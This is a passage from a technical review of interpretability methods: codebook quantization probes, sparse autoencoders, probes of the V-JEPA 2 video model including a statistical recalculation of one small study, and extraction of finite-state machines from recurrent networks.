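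Two experiments support this account. In the first, Lu and colleagues trained an image network without quantization, then placed the codes with k-means before starting ordinary vector-quantized training. Codebook utilization still fell, so a bad starting position can't be the whole explanation. In the second, they varied the encoder's learning rate from a tenth to ten times its normal value. At higher rates, the encoder drifted more and the codebook collapsed. When they added two protections against collapse, the encoder still drifted more at higher rates, but the codebook stayed in use.

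One of these protections moves both the winning code and nearby codes towards each vector, and the other replaces unused codes. On ImageNet photographs, with 65,536 codes, standard training used 1.4% of the codebook. Moving the nearby codes as well raised this to 99.1%, and adding replacement raised it to 100%. A moving average alone reached only 4.5%. Other remedies in the same comparison also reached 100%, such as shrinking the vectors from 128 dimensions to 8, or passing all codes through one shared linear layer so that each update moves every code.

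During training, Garg and colleagues instead assign each vector at random to one of its five nearest codes, with closer codes more likely. This had little effect on perplexity, which was 211 with their settings and 207 when they always chose the nearest code. Raising the commitment loss weight $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 had a much larger effect, reducing perplexity from 210 to 24.

Using every code does not guarantee a good codebook. Two of the ImageNet methods used all 65,536 codes, but one reconstructed images noticeably better than the other.

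### How much the probe can reshape the data

With a frozen model, the stored activations cannot drift. Whether anything else can drift depends on what the probe trains.

If only the codebook is trainable, the method amounts to k-means. Lu and colleagues show that updating the codes one example at a time converges to a k-means solution under standard conditions. Some codes may still go unused if they start far from any data.

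A trained projection can collapse if its only objective is to minimize the distance between vectors and codes. Setting $W$ to zero maps every activation to the same vector, $z=\mathrm{norm}(b)$, which one code can match exactly, giving zero loss and a perplexity of 1. Normalization doesn't prevent this, because it fixes the scale of the vectors without requiring them to differ. Resets can keep other codes in use, but they provide no training signal about which differences the projection should preserve.

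A reconstruction target keeps a trained encoder from mapping every activation to the same code, because the decoder could not then recover the different activations. But the encoder can still exaggerate the gaps between groups. For example, if activations are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a nonlinear encoder could push everything below one half towards 0 and everything above it towards 1. Training favours this because the commitment loss falls as the two groups tighten, while the decoder receives only the code and so loses the differences within each half either way. Well-separated clusters in a trained encoder's output are therefore poor evidence that the model's own activations are grouped.

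In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) fine-tune the language model itself with codebooks inserted into its layers. The resulting model computes with codes, but it differs from the original, so its codes are weaker evidence about what the original contained.

### Codes as concepts in language models

In Vector Quantized Latent Concepts, or VQLC, Yu and colleagues train an encoder, a codebook of 400 entries and a decoder on activations from the last layer of a frozen language model. The encoder adds a small nonlinear correction to a linear projection. Tokens that share a code form what they call a concept. They tested the method on judging movie reviews as positive or negative, detecting toxic comments and sorting news by topic. The models were BERT and RoBERTa, both fine-tuned for these tasks beforehand, and Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, which they only prompted.

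In the removal test also used on clusters, VQLC changed the model's confidence more than either k-means or hierarchical clustering in 7 of 12 combinations of model and task. On toxic comments with Llama, the change was 0.123 for VQLC, 0.080 for hierarchical clustering, and 0.050 for k-means. With RoBERTa, the three methods never differed by more than 0.02.

The paper also tests a purely linear encoder, which helps show how much the reshaping contributes. Both learned versions in the table have a decoder and a reconstruction target:

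| Change in confidence | K-means | Linear encoder | Nonlinear encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, reviews | 0.499 | 0.487 | 0.493 |
| RoBERTa, news | 0.718 | 0.717 | 0.726 |
| Qwen, reviews | 0.063 | 0.078 | 0.090 |
| Qwen, news | 0.203 | 0.191 | 0.195 |

Transforming the activations clearly helps only for Qwen on reviews. One weakness of the test is that it averages encoder outputs to get each concept's direction, then removes that direction from the original activation. The two spaces have the same number of dimensions, but the loss doesn't force them to align.

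Three language models, rather than people, ranked the explanations from each method for 600 examples. VQLC had the best average rank in 8 of 12 combinations. None of the eight involved Llama, although with that model VQLC had the largest effect on confidence in all three tasks. So a direction can affect the output even if other language models don't find its tokens a convincing explanation.

VQLC took about nine minutes to process 500,000 tokens, two minutes longer than k-means, but it used 2.5 gigabytes of memory, a seventh of what k-means used. Hierarchical clustering took about three and a half hours for 100,000 tokens. VQLC used less memory than k-means largely because it processes the tokens in small batches, which some versions of k-means can also do.

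### Predicting a later layer

Garg and colleagues' method, CLVQ-VAE, reads activations from one layer and tries to predict those of a later layer, for example from layer 8 to layer 12 in BERT. The idea is that the codes should capture what the model carries forward. The encoder has limited freedom:

$$z=(1-\alpha)h+\alpha\,\mathrm{LN}(Wh+b),$$

where LN is a normalization and training chooses $\alpha$ but cannot raise it above 0.5. At least half of the original activation therefore stays in the mixture, which keeps the codes closer to the model's own coordinates.

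The CLVQ-VAE paper used the same four model families and three tasks as VQLC. For each text, it took the code of the most influential word and removed that code's direction from a vector representing the whole text. It then measured the accuracy of a separate probe trained to do the task from such vectors. CLVQ-VAE lowered accuracy the most in 5 of the 12 combinations of model and task, and hierarchical clustering did so in 3. CLVQ-VAE lowered accuracy more than clustering in 8 of the 12, but less in all three with Llama.

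The paper's headline figure is a 93% drop for RoBERTa on movie reviews, where a probe's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 5.9%. If the removal had erased the sentiment, accuracy should have fallen to around 50%, the rate for guessing between two answers. At 5.9%, the probe was nearly always wrong, and reversing its answers would make it right 94% of the time. The removal therefore seems to have pushed the vectors across the probe's decision boundary without erasing the information. The effect depended on the direction removed, since removing a random direction left accuracy at 82% and removing the direction of another active code left it at 62%. The same method trained to reconstruct a single layer reached 6.3%, so predicting a later layer made almost no difference here. These scores are for a separate probe, so they don't show that RoBERTa's own answer depends on the code.

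In the human evaluation, 14 people looked at word clouds for 19 movie-review sentences, without seeing the sentences, and guessed whether the model had classified each one as positive or negative. Their guesses matched the model's output 78% of the time with CLVQ-VAE and 54% with hierarchical clustering. They also agreed with each other more when using CLVQ-VAE. This is encouraging, but the 24-point gap amounts to fewer than five sentences, and adding annotators does not make up for having so few sentences.

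The codes in RoBERTa often match the sentiment of the whole review. The word *entertainment* gets one code in a negative review and another in a positive one, and for each of these two codes, over 90% of the words assigned to it come from reviews with the matching sentiment. RoBERTa had been fine-tuned to classify these reviews as positive or negative, so by layer 8 it may have already added the review's sentiment to the activations of every word.

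The codes also do not have to carry all the information, because CLVQ-VAE's decoder, a six-layer transformer, receives the unquantized vectors as well. That may explain why letting $\alpha$ rise to 1 reduced perplexity from 211 to 63 but left the prediction error unchanged. When the decoder had no access to the unquantized vectors, the codes usually became more alike and removing them usually had less effect. The paper gives the amount of computation only as formulas. It grows with the square of the text's length, and each pair of layers needs its own training run.

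### When one code is too coarse

Replacing a vector with a single code loses detail, as it did with Mandarin tones, and Lu and colleagues argue that it can lose more when the encoder was frozen from the start. In ordinary training, the commitment loss trains the encoder to produce outputs close to the codes. A frozen encoder cannot adapt this way, and its activations may not be clustered enough for the codes to preserve fine detail. Their method for images trains everything together for about 50 of 70 epochs before freezing the encoder.

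This part of their argument relies on other researchers' finding that quantizers added to pretrained image networks often need extra training of the decoder or another component to recover detail. They did not test an encoder that was frozen from the start. Letting the encoder adapt solves the problem if the goal is to compress images. If the goal is to study a model's activations, adapting the encoder defeats the purpose because it changes them, and a large reconstruction error is itself a useful finding.

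Residual quantization keeps more detail without changing the encoder. It quantizes the vector, subtracts the chosen code, and quantizes what is left with another codebook:

$$r_0=z,\qquad k_m=\arg\min_j\lVert r_{m-1}-e^{(m)}_j\rVert^2,\qquad r_m=r_{m-1}-e^{(m)}_{k_m}.$$

The sum of the chosen codes approximates $z$. Suppose $z$ is 7.3, the first codebook contains 0, 5 and 10, and the second contains −2, 0 and 2. The entry nearest to 7.3 in the first codebook is 5, which leaves 2.3. The entry nearest to 2.3 in the second is 2, so the approximation is 7, with an error of 0.3. Two codebooks of 256 entries each provide 65,536 combinations but store only 512 vectors.

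Later codes are harder to interpret because they are corrections. In the example, the code for "add 2" turns 5 into 7 and 10 into 12, so what it indicates about the activation depends on the code before it.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder also describes an activation as a sum, but it draws all the parts from one large dictionary and gives each part its own strength:

$$a=\mathrm{TopK}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_eh+b_e)\bigr),\qquad \hat h=\sum_j a_jd_j+b_d.$$

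ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and TopK keeps only the largest few. The nonzero $a_j$ are the strengths of the active features, and the vectors $d_j$ are their directions. Some versions replace TopK with a penalty on the sum of the strengths. A codebook is the special case in which exactly one $a_j$ equals 1 and the rest are zero. The motivation is the superposition hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions and using only a few at a time. If that is right, an activation for a French horn on a beach should have one feature for the horn and another for the beach, whereas a codebook would need one code for the combination.

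Tjitrahardja (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations*, applied this to a frozen V-JEPA 2. The data were 5,000 eight-second clips filmed from the wearer's point of view, and in half of them an object changed physically, for example in shape or texture. The autoencoder described each token with at most 32 of 16,384 features and reproduced 71% of the variance in the activations. A linear probe on these features detected changes with an AUROC of 0.751, compared with 0.702 for a probe on the original activations. (AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random clip with a change above a random clip without one.)

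The features cannot add information about the change, by the data-processing inequality, but they may make that information easier for a linear probe to use. They also give the probe 524,288 numbers per clip instead of 32,768. The two probes were trained with different software and settings, and the result comes from a single split of the data. For these reasons, the advantage may not be due to sparsity.

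Tjitrahardja then examined five clips for each of the ten features whose activity rose most around the moment of change. Five of the ten features had a recognizable theme, such as a hand shifting its grip on an object. Across all features, the strongest correlation between the time of a feature's peak and the time of the change was 0.15. With 16,384 features and 1,000 clips, chance alone would produce a correlation nearly that large.

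Yu and colleagues compared VQLC with existing sparse autoencoders on a newer Qwen model. They grouped tokens by their strongest autoencoder feature and removed each group's average activation. For news, this changed the model's confidence by 0.338, compared with 0.444 for VQLC, and the gap was wider for the other tasks. But this method treats the autoencoder as a codebook and ignores all but the strongest feature of each token. When they instead switched off the five strongest features, the change on toxic comments was 0.327, slightly more than VQLC's 0.304, though VQLC still had a larger effect on the other two tasks.

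### Comparing with random features

A dictionary with tens of thousands of entries will contain some that match a human concept by luck. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this matching luck could explain. They compared ordinary sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 with versions in which some parameters stayed at or near their random starting values. One version froze the feature directions $d_j$, another froze the encoder weights $W_e$, and a milder one let the directions move but kept their cosine similarity with the starting values at 0.8 or more.

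The mild version came close to full training on almost every measure. It scored 0.88 on interpretability, against 0.90 for full training. For this score, one language model describes a feature from examples, and another uses the description to predict which new texts activate the feature. The mild version also did as well or better at causal editing, which tests whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about the language spoken in Paris.

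Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests cannot confirm that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. However, the mild version still leaves plenty of room for learning. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can also have a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any other direction. The fully random versions are a better test, and their results are mixed. With random directions, the best single feature predicted topics such as sentiment or profession with 70% accuracy, the same as after full training. But the causal editing score fell from about 0.73 to around 0.6, and the share of variance reproduced fell from 0.85 to about 0.6. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 on interpretability.

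Their experiment with artificial data is more damaging, because the true features were known. They built 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four kinds of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all common ones. The fourth, the TopK design that Tjitrahardja used, recovered 43%. Tjitrahardja's autoencoder also reproduced 71% of the variance, so that figure alone is a poor guide to how many of its 16,384 features correspond to anything in V-JEPA 2. A partly random autoencoder trained on the same clips would be a useful comparison.

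## A frozen video model read through eight symbols

The sparse autoencoder that Tjitrahardja trained on V-JEPA 2 has 16,384 features. In March 2026, Liu read the same model through a codebook of eight codes and reported that the codes differ significantly between types of action. The study is small enough to recalculate by hand, and the recalculated differences are not significant.

V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video. It predicts activations instead of pixels, so it produces no images that show what it has learned. Liu wanted to make its activations readable without attaching a component with its own knowledge, such as a language model.

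### From 1,568 tokens to one symbol

The clips came from Kinetics-mini, a collection of short videos of human actions. Liu selected up to ten clips each of archery, bowling, kite flying, high jump and marching. Each clip's sixteen frames of 224 by 224 pixels give 8 × 14 × 14 = 1,568 tokens, each a vector of 1,024 numbers. The program loaded clips in batches of 16 and dropped the incomplete last batch, so 48 clips supplied the 75,264 vectors that trained the probe.

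The probe is a vector quantizer without a decoder. It projects each vector to 256 dimensions and rescales it to length 1. A moving average updates the codes, and only the commitment loss, which pulls vectors towards their codes, trains the projection. After 3,000 training steps, each clip gets one symbol, the most common code among its 1,568 tokens.

Liu then compared three pairs of actions, using each pair as a proxy for a physical property. Archery and bowling differ in grip, kite flying and high jump in the shape of the main object, and marching and archery in how the motion unfolds over time.

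This was not the first design. An earlier version averaged the 196 tokens of each time step before quantizing them. It used only 5% of the codebook, and the grip comparison gave a p-value of 0.357. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the symbols had nothing to do with the actions.) Liu also tried three combinations of settings for training the codebook:

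| Moving-average decay | Weight of commitment loss | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.25 | Collapse, under 5% of codes in use |
| 0.95 | 1.0 | Collapse |
| 0.90 | 2.0 | Stable, 62.5% of codes in use |

With eight codes, using just one would give 12.5% utilization, so the figures of 5% and below must come from a larger codebook or be mistaken. If the codebook size changed too, the table does not show that the other two settings prevented the collapse. The order of events also matters, because a researcher who changes the design after a test fails and stops once it passes will find significant results more often than the final p-value indicates.

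### The reported results

Five of the eight codes stayed in use, and all three comparisons passed Liu's threshold of p < 0.01:

| Comparison | p-value | "Mutual information (bits)" | "JSD" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archery and bowling | 1.19 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.036 | 0.190 |
| Kite flying and high jump | 1.19 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.036 | 0.190 |
| Marching and archery | below 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.117 | 0.342 |

Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two distributions differ. Code 5 was the most common symbol for every action, which Liu takes as evidence that different actions share a core of activations. Liu also takes the larger values for marching as a sign that the model is most sensitive to motion over time.

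Liu credits these differences entirely to V-JEPA 2, because the encoder is frozen and the codebook receives no labels.

Liu concedes that the actions differ in more than the intended property, since archery takes place outdoors and bowling indoors, and that eight codes may be too few to show finer distinctions. Liu also acknowledges that the statistical tests treat the tokens of a clip as independent, although they come from the same scene. A permutation test, which shuffles the labels, would have been more rigorous, but Liu expected it to leave the conclusions unchanged because the p-values were so low.

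### Recalculating the results

The following recalculation is new and does not come from Liu or any other published source. It starts from the percentages in Liu's charts. With ten clips per action, they correspond to these counts:

| | Code 5 | Code 4 | Code 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archery | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Bowling | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Kite flying | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| High jump | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Marching | 7 | 2 | 1 |

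For archery and bowling, the entropy of the label is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Nineteen of the twenty clips have code 5. Ten of them show archery and nine show bowling, so 0.692 nats of uncertainty remain. The one clip with code 4 leaves none. The mutual information is therefore

$$0.693-\tfrac{19}{20}\times0.692\approx0.036\text{ nats}.$$

The same calculation for marching and archery gives 0.117 nats. Both results match the published figures, which are therefore in nats, not bits. In bits they would be 0.052 and 0.169, so the mistake understates the effects. But the first figure depends on a single bowling clip, and the second on three marching clips.

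The "JSD" column adds no further evidence. For two groups of equal size, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same number as the mutual information between group and code. The published values are its square roots, √0.036 = 0.190 and √0.117 = 0.342. (The corresponding function in SciPy, a widely used Python library, returns this square root, which may explain the mix-up.)

Liu also reports that the mutual information was at least 3.6 million times that of a random baseline. The baseline came from feeding noise through the same pipeline, which gave a mutual information of practically zero. To avoid dividing by zero, the formula adds 10⁻⁸ to the baseline, and the mutual information of 0.036 divided by 10⁻⁸ is 3.6 million. The ratio only had to exceed 5 to pass, so a mutual information of 0.0000001 would have been enough.

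Fisher's exact test suits samples this small. If the 20 clips are divided at random between the two actions, ten each, the p-value is the probability of an outcome no more likely than the observed one. For archery and bowling, the one odd clip is equally likely to fall in either action, so the p-value is 1.0. The same is true for kite flying and high jump. For marching and archery, all three odd clips fall in the same action in 21% of the divisions, so the p-value is about 0.21.

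A chi-squared test with the usual continuity correction for two-by-two tables gives exactly the published p-value of 1.19 × 10⁻⁴ if each clip counts 16 times, which makes the table 160 and 0 against 144 and 16. Counting each marching clip 16 times also gives a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. The number 16 may be left over from the earlier design, which gave each clip a sequence of 16 symbols. Treating all 1,568 tokens as independent, as Liu describes, would have given p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁰. Counting clips repeatedly does not change the mutual information, which depends only on proportions.

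A difference between 0% and 10% could be real, but ten clips per action are too few to establish it. At the same percentages, Fisher's test would require about 80 clips per action to give a p-value below 0.01.

### Information that appears by chance

Even if symbols and actions were unrelated, the estimated mutual information would usually be above zero, which is why adjusted mutual information subtracts the average for random groupings. For unrelated variables in a table with $r$ rows and $c$ columns, $2N$ times the estimate in nats approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $(r-1)(c-1)$ degrees of freedom. The mean of that distribution is its number of degrees of freedom, so the average estimate is about

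$$\frac{(r-1)(c-1)}{2N}.$$

With 20 clips, this is 0.025 nats for two codes and 0.05 nats for three. The approximation is rough when some codes are rare, but here it is easy to list every possible outcome. In the bowling comparison, any shuffle of the labels gives 0.036 nats, exactly as much as the real labels. In the marching comparison, shuffling gives:

| Where the three odd clips end up | Share of shuffles | Mutual information |
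|---|---|---|
| All three in the same action | 21% | 0.117 nats |
| Both code-4 clips in one action, the code-3 clip in the other | 26% | 0.105 nats |
| One code-4 clip in each action | 53% | 0.036 nats |

The average is 0.071 nats, so chance alone would produce well over half of the published 0.117.

A permutation test shuffles the labels many times, recomputes the statistic each time and reports how often the shuffled value is at least as high as the real one. The shuffle must keep all tokens from a clip under the same label. If tokens from one clip could get different labels, the shuffled groups would be much more alike than two real groups of ten clips, and almost any difference would look significant.

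A researcher can shuffle by clip without reducing each clip to one symbol. They could record the share of each clip's tokens that has each code, measure how far the average shares differ between two actions, and then shuffle the clip labels. Twenty clips can be divided into two groups of ten in 184,756 ways, so the p-value could be as low as about 1 in 92,000. Liu's data might pass such a test.

Reducing each clip to its most common code loses most of the information in the codes. The five active codes had a perplexity of 4.6, close to the maximum of 5, so code 5 can account for at most about 37% of the tokens. Yet it was the most common code in 45 of the 50 clips. A clip with code 5 on 30% of its tokens and code 4 on 29% gets the same symbol as a clip with code 5 on every token. The symbol shared by all five actions is therefore weak evidence for a common core of activations.

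Repeated counting also affects studies that fit probes. *Frozen in a Frame* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested small world models that compute each activation from a single frame, which cannot show how fast anything is moving. When Zhang and colleagues split the data by frame, a velocity probe still explained about 86% of the variation in velocity (an R² of about 0.86), because nearly identical neighbouring frames ended up in both the training and the test data. When they kept whole episodes together, linear probes for velocity did no better than probes trained on shuffled labels.

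Tjitrahardja avoided this leak by splitting the data by video, but the 2,000 test clips came from only 60 videos. The sparse features' lead over the original activations is therefore less certain than it would be with 2,000 independent clips.

### How the probe can create groups

The commitment loss points to a separate problem that more clips would not solve. It fell from 0.0086 to below 0.0001 in the first 200 training steps. If the program averages the loss over the 256 dimensions, as the starting value suggests, a typical vector began with a cosine similarity of about 0.45 to its code and ended above 0.99. If the program does not average, the vectors ended even closer to their codes.

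The encoder was frozen, so this change happened inside the probe. Moving each code to the centre of its group could have raised the similarity only to about 0.67, the square root of 0.45. The rest of the increase must have come from the projection, which learned to place the vectors almost exactly on the codes.

A linear projection followed by rescaling can produce groups from data that has none. Suppose the activations form a round cloud centred on zero, and the projection keeps only one direction, $u$. Each activation $h$ becomes $(u\cdot h)\,a$, where $a$ is a fixed vector. Rescaling to length 1 turns this into $a/\lVert a\rVert$ if $u\cdot h$ is positive and $-a/\lVert a\rVert$ if it is negative. The smooth cloud is now two points, which two codes can match with zero loss.

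The loss would also be near zero if the projection had mapped all the vectors to one tiny region, leaving no groups for the five codes to match. Comparing the distances between codes with the distances among vectors assigned the same code would distinguish the two cases. Neither result would show that V-JEPA 2's own activations form groups, which requires measuring them before any trained projection.

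Liu's argument from the frozen encoder therefore fails for groups. It works better for a link between symbols and actions, because a codebook trained without labels cannot create a reliable link by itself. But even a reliable link might come from the pixels rather than from V-JEPA 2's training.

Mehta and Baviskar (2026), in *CALIPER*, show how large this effect can be. In 2,000 simulated episodes, a puck strikes a box of unknown mass and friction twice, and a linear readout of frozen features has to predict how far the box will slide after a third strike. These are the R² values:

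| | Fixed camera, empty table | Varied camera, lighting and clutter |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.995 | 0.974 |
| Raw pixels | 0.996 | 0.861 |
| Untrained transformer | 0.977 | 0.476 |
| Speed of the third strike only | 0.524 | 0.514 |

With a fixed camera, the distance the box slides after the first two strikes determines its pixel position, which even an untrained network preserves. V-JEPA 2's training showed a clear advantage only when the view changed from clip to clip. An untrained encoder would be a useful comparison for Liu's study too, since any network would produce different outputs for an outdoor archery range and an indoor bowling lane.

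### Continuous probes of the same encoders

Several other 2026 studies provide much stronger evidence. They probed V-JEPA 2 or its successor, V-JEPA 2.1, for physical properties without turning the activations into codes.

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to every layer of the network, using simulated videos of a single ball (392 with constant velocity and 280 with constant acceleration). The probes could recover speed from the earliest layers, but direction only from about a third of the way through the network, where its R² reached 0.97. At the same depth, probe accuracy rose from near chance to about 85–95% in distinguishing physically possible videos from impossible ones, such as those where an object vanishes.

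Motion direction seems poorly suited to a codebook. Joseph and colleagues found that direction-selective units form a ring, with each unit responding most to one angle and gradually less to others. Eight codes would divide such a ring into arcs whose positions depend on training. The simulated balls moved in only eight directions, so these videos can't show whether the activations fill the gaps between those directions. Information about motion direction also takes up many dimensions. The team had to remove 40 to 50 probe directions, one after another, before motion direction became unreadable.

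The possible-or-impossible judgement was easiest to read in the middle layers and harder to read towards the output, where Liu took the activations. The ball findings were weaker when Joseph and colleagues probed videos with several objects. Direction again became readable about a third of the way through the network, but the R² for velocity was only around 0.2.

Whether a probe finds physics can depend more on the probe than on the encoder. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, compared a linear probe on averaged activations with an attentive probe, a small transformer that receives all the tokens. They tested both on two collections of possible and impossible videos. IntPhys2 groups its videos into scenes of four, and a scene counts as correct only if both possible videos score higher than both impossible ones. MVP has pairs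 of similar videos with opposite answers, and both answers must be right. For V-JEPA 2, the percentages correct were:

| | IntPhys2 scenes | MVP pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 38.6 | 47.9 |
| Attentive probe | 66.0 | 94.4 |
| Attentive probe trained on shuffled labels | 11.8 | 8.8 |
| Random scores or guesses | 16.7 | 25.0 |

Punzo and colleagues kept each scene or pair entirely in either the training or the test data, and shuffled labels only within scenes or pairs. The low scores after shuffling show that the attentive probe needs a real link between videos and labels. The scores were below chance, probably because the videos in a pair look so alike that an uninformed probe gives both the same answer, which is always wrong for one of them.

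The MVP result is more solid than the IntPhys2 result. MVP has 989 test pairs, while IntPhys2 has only 51 test scenes, and the attentive probe's IntPhys2 score had a standard deviation of 11.8 points across three training runs. Shuffling the frames of the IntPhys2 videos also left the attentive probe's score for V-JEPA 2.1 unchanged, so that score did not depend on the order of events.

Mehta and Baviskar also probed for mass and friction directly, using the scene with a fixed camera. V-JEPA 2 gave R² values of 0.965 and 0.904, but raw pixels gave 0.983 and 0.940, so these high values do not show that V-JEPA 2 infers either property. The slide predictions with a changing camera are better evidence. When the earlier clips came from a different box, the accuracy of those predictions fell to the level reached by knowing only the speed.

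Kim, Kim and Choi (2026), in *V-JEPA-LM*, tested whether a language model attached to V-JEPA 2.1 can use the speed information that a probe can read from the video model's features. The task was to judge whether one copy of a clip ran faster than another, slower or at the same speed. A linear probe on the frozen features was right on 86.7% of 540 items, with clips from the same source kept together. The attached language model, trained on ordinary captions and questions, scored 33.7%, which is chance. After Kim and colleagues added training questions whose answers depend on such differences, it scored 92.8%.

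Here the language model made the encoder appear to capture less information than it does, which is the opposite of Liu's worry about attached language models.

Force is harder to read than motion. *Can Visual World Models See Force?* (Tristram, Killeen and Navab, 2026) probed 13 models on videos with synchronized force measurements. The probe computes one weighted sum for each token and takes the highest value at each time step. For most models, it could detect when a gripper touched something, but not how hard it pushed. It did best on V-JEPA 2.1, but with a camera on the gripper it explained only 17% (standard error 6 points) of the variation in contact force in one of the two datasets. When the camera showed the person's view, the probe did worse than always guessing the average force.

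Tristram and colleagues computed these standard errors by resampling whole scenes, so that thousands of similar frames did not count as independent evidence. But the dataset had only six test scenes, so the standard errors are themselves rough.

The results on force may be weak partly because V-JEPA never had to predict it. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small world models in a simulator where a robot finger pushes objects that look the same but differ in stiffness. Receiving touch signals as input did not make stiffness linearly readable (R² of −0.01). A model that never received touch signals as input but learned to predict them reached an R² of 0.43.

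Codes can carry physical information from V-JEPA 2 if training rewards them for it. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (Kaszyński, 2026) used 600 simulated collisions between identical-looking balls. Four networks each saw part of a frozen encoder's activations for a clip and sent two symbols from an alphabet of five. A receiver had to use the symbols to decide which of two clips had the higher mass ratio between the balls and which had the more elastic collision. Accuracy was 87.4% with V-JEPA 2 and 77.7% with DINOv2, an encoder trained on still images.

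The senders learned from the receiver's mistakes, so the symbols do not show that V-JEPA 2's activations were already grouped by mass or elasticity. Both properties took five evenly spaced values, and the senders could learn to divide a smooth range wherever it helped the receiver most.

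## Recovering finite-state machines from hidden states

A codebook sorts activations into groups but does not record which group follows which. If a network reads its input one symbol at a time, researchers can treat the groups as states and record the transitions between them to build a small finite-state machine, which is much easier to inspect than the network. Researchers have argued since the 1990s about whether the networks really contain the machines extracted this way.

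### A two-state machine and a one-number network

A finite-state machine for classifying strings has a finite set of states, a starting state, a rule $\delta$ that gives the next state for each state and input symbol, and a set of accepting states. It accepts a string if reading the string leaves it in an accepting state. For example, the parity machine accepts strings with an even number of 1s. It has two states, even and odd, and starts in the even state, which is the only accepting state. Reading a 1 switches the state, and reading a 0 leaves it unchanged. A set of strings is a regular language if some finite-state machine accepts exactly those strings.

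A recurrent network also updates a state after each symbol, but its hidden state is a vector of numbers. In the "second-order" networks of the early studies, each symbol has its own weight matrix:

$$h_t=\tanh(W_{x_t}h_{t-1}+b_{x_t}).$$

Here $x_t$ is the current symbol, and tanh maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. An Elman network, another simple type, multiplies the previous state by the same matrix at every step and adds a vector for the current symbol.

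One hidden number is enough to compute parity. Let $W_0=3$, $W_1=-3$, $b=0$ and $h_0=-1$, and let the output be "even" whenever $h$ is negative. On 1101, the hidden states are 0.995, −0.995, −0.995 and 0.995. They stay near these two values on strings of any length, so they form two clusters that match the machine's two states.

### From hidden states to a machine

Most extraction methods follow a pattern that Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, describes:

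1. Run many strings through the frozen network and store the hidden state after every symbol.
2. Cluster the hidden states. Each cluster becomes a state of the machine.
3. For each cluster and symbol, count which cluster comes next.
4. If the counts conflict, keep the most common transition.
5. Minimize the machine by merging states that behave identically.
6. Compare the machine with the network on new strings, including longer ones.

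Suppose clustering a parity network returns three clusters, with these invented counts:

| Cluster | Output | Next after 0 | Next after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | even | A 96, C 4 | B 100 |
| B | odd | B 100 | C 97, A 3 |
| C | even | C 100 | B 98, C 2 |

Minimization first separates the clusters by output, into {A, C} and {B}. It then splits a group whenever the same symbol takes two of its members to different groups. A and C both stay in {A, C} after a 0 and go to B after a 1, so they merge, and the result is the parity machine.

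The majority vote also discards evidence. The four moves from A to C are harmless, because A and C are the same state. But the two moves from C to C after a 1 mean either that the network made a mistake or that cluster C mixes even and odd points. It would help if researchers reported how often the vote overruled a transition.

A machine extracted to explain a frozen network should reproduce the network's mistakes as well as its correct answers. The test strings also need some balance between accepted and rejected strings. For the language of strings that contain only the letter *a*, a machine that rejects everything is right on all but one of the 1,048,576 strings of length 20 over *a* and *b*.

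*Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (Giles, Miller and colleagues, 1992) was among the first papers to extract machines this way. Early versions formed the states from a grid that cut each coordinate into equal intervals. Two intervals per coordinate give 8 cells for 3 coordinates but about $10^{30}$ for 100. The search keeps only cells that the network reaches, but Marzouk notes that their number still becomes enormous for modern recurrent networks. Many later methods instead use k-means with more clusters than the machine should need, then remove the surplus states by minimization.

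### When hidden states must form regions

These methods rely on the clustering hypothesis, that the hidden states of a network trained on a regular language form clusters that match the states of a machine. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved a version of it. If a network robustly performs a finite-state computation, its state space must contain separate regions for the states of the smallest machine that does the same. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* spells out the main condition. If $X_i$ is the region for state $i$, and $f_x$ is the network's update on symbol $x$, then

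$$f_x(X_i)\subseteq X_{\delta(i,x)}.$$

Each symbol must move every point in a region into the region for the correct next state. The regions have some width, so a small disturbance does not push a point out.

The parity network would not work robustly with weights of ±0.9 instead of ±3. A 1 would still flip the sign of $h$ and a 0 would still preserve it, so in exact arithmetic the network would classify every string correctly. But the size of $h$ would shrink towards zero, from 0.72 after one symbol to 0.18 after ten and less than 0.003 after fifty. No fixed gap would separate the even and odd points, and noise of 0.01 would eventually make the output useless. With weights of ±3, each step pulls $h$ back towards ±0.995. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, blamed similar instability for the errors that trained networks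 make on long strings.

Casey's regions need not be compact, so the theorem does not guarantee that k-means will find them. Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, trained one network whose hidden states formed no obvious clusters, but a finer analysis still extracted a machine with seven states.

### Testing the clustering hypothesis

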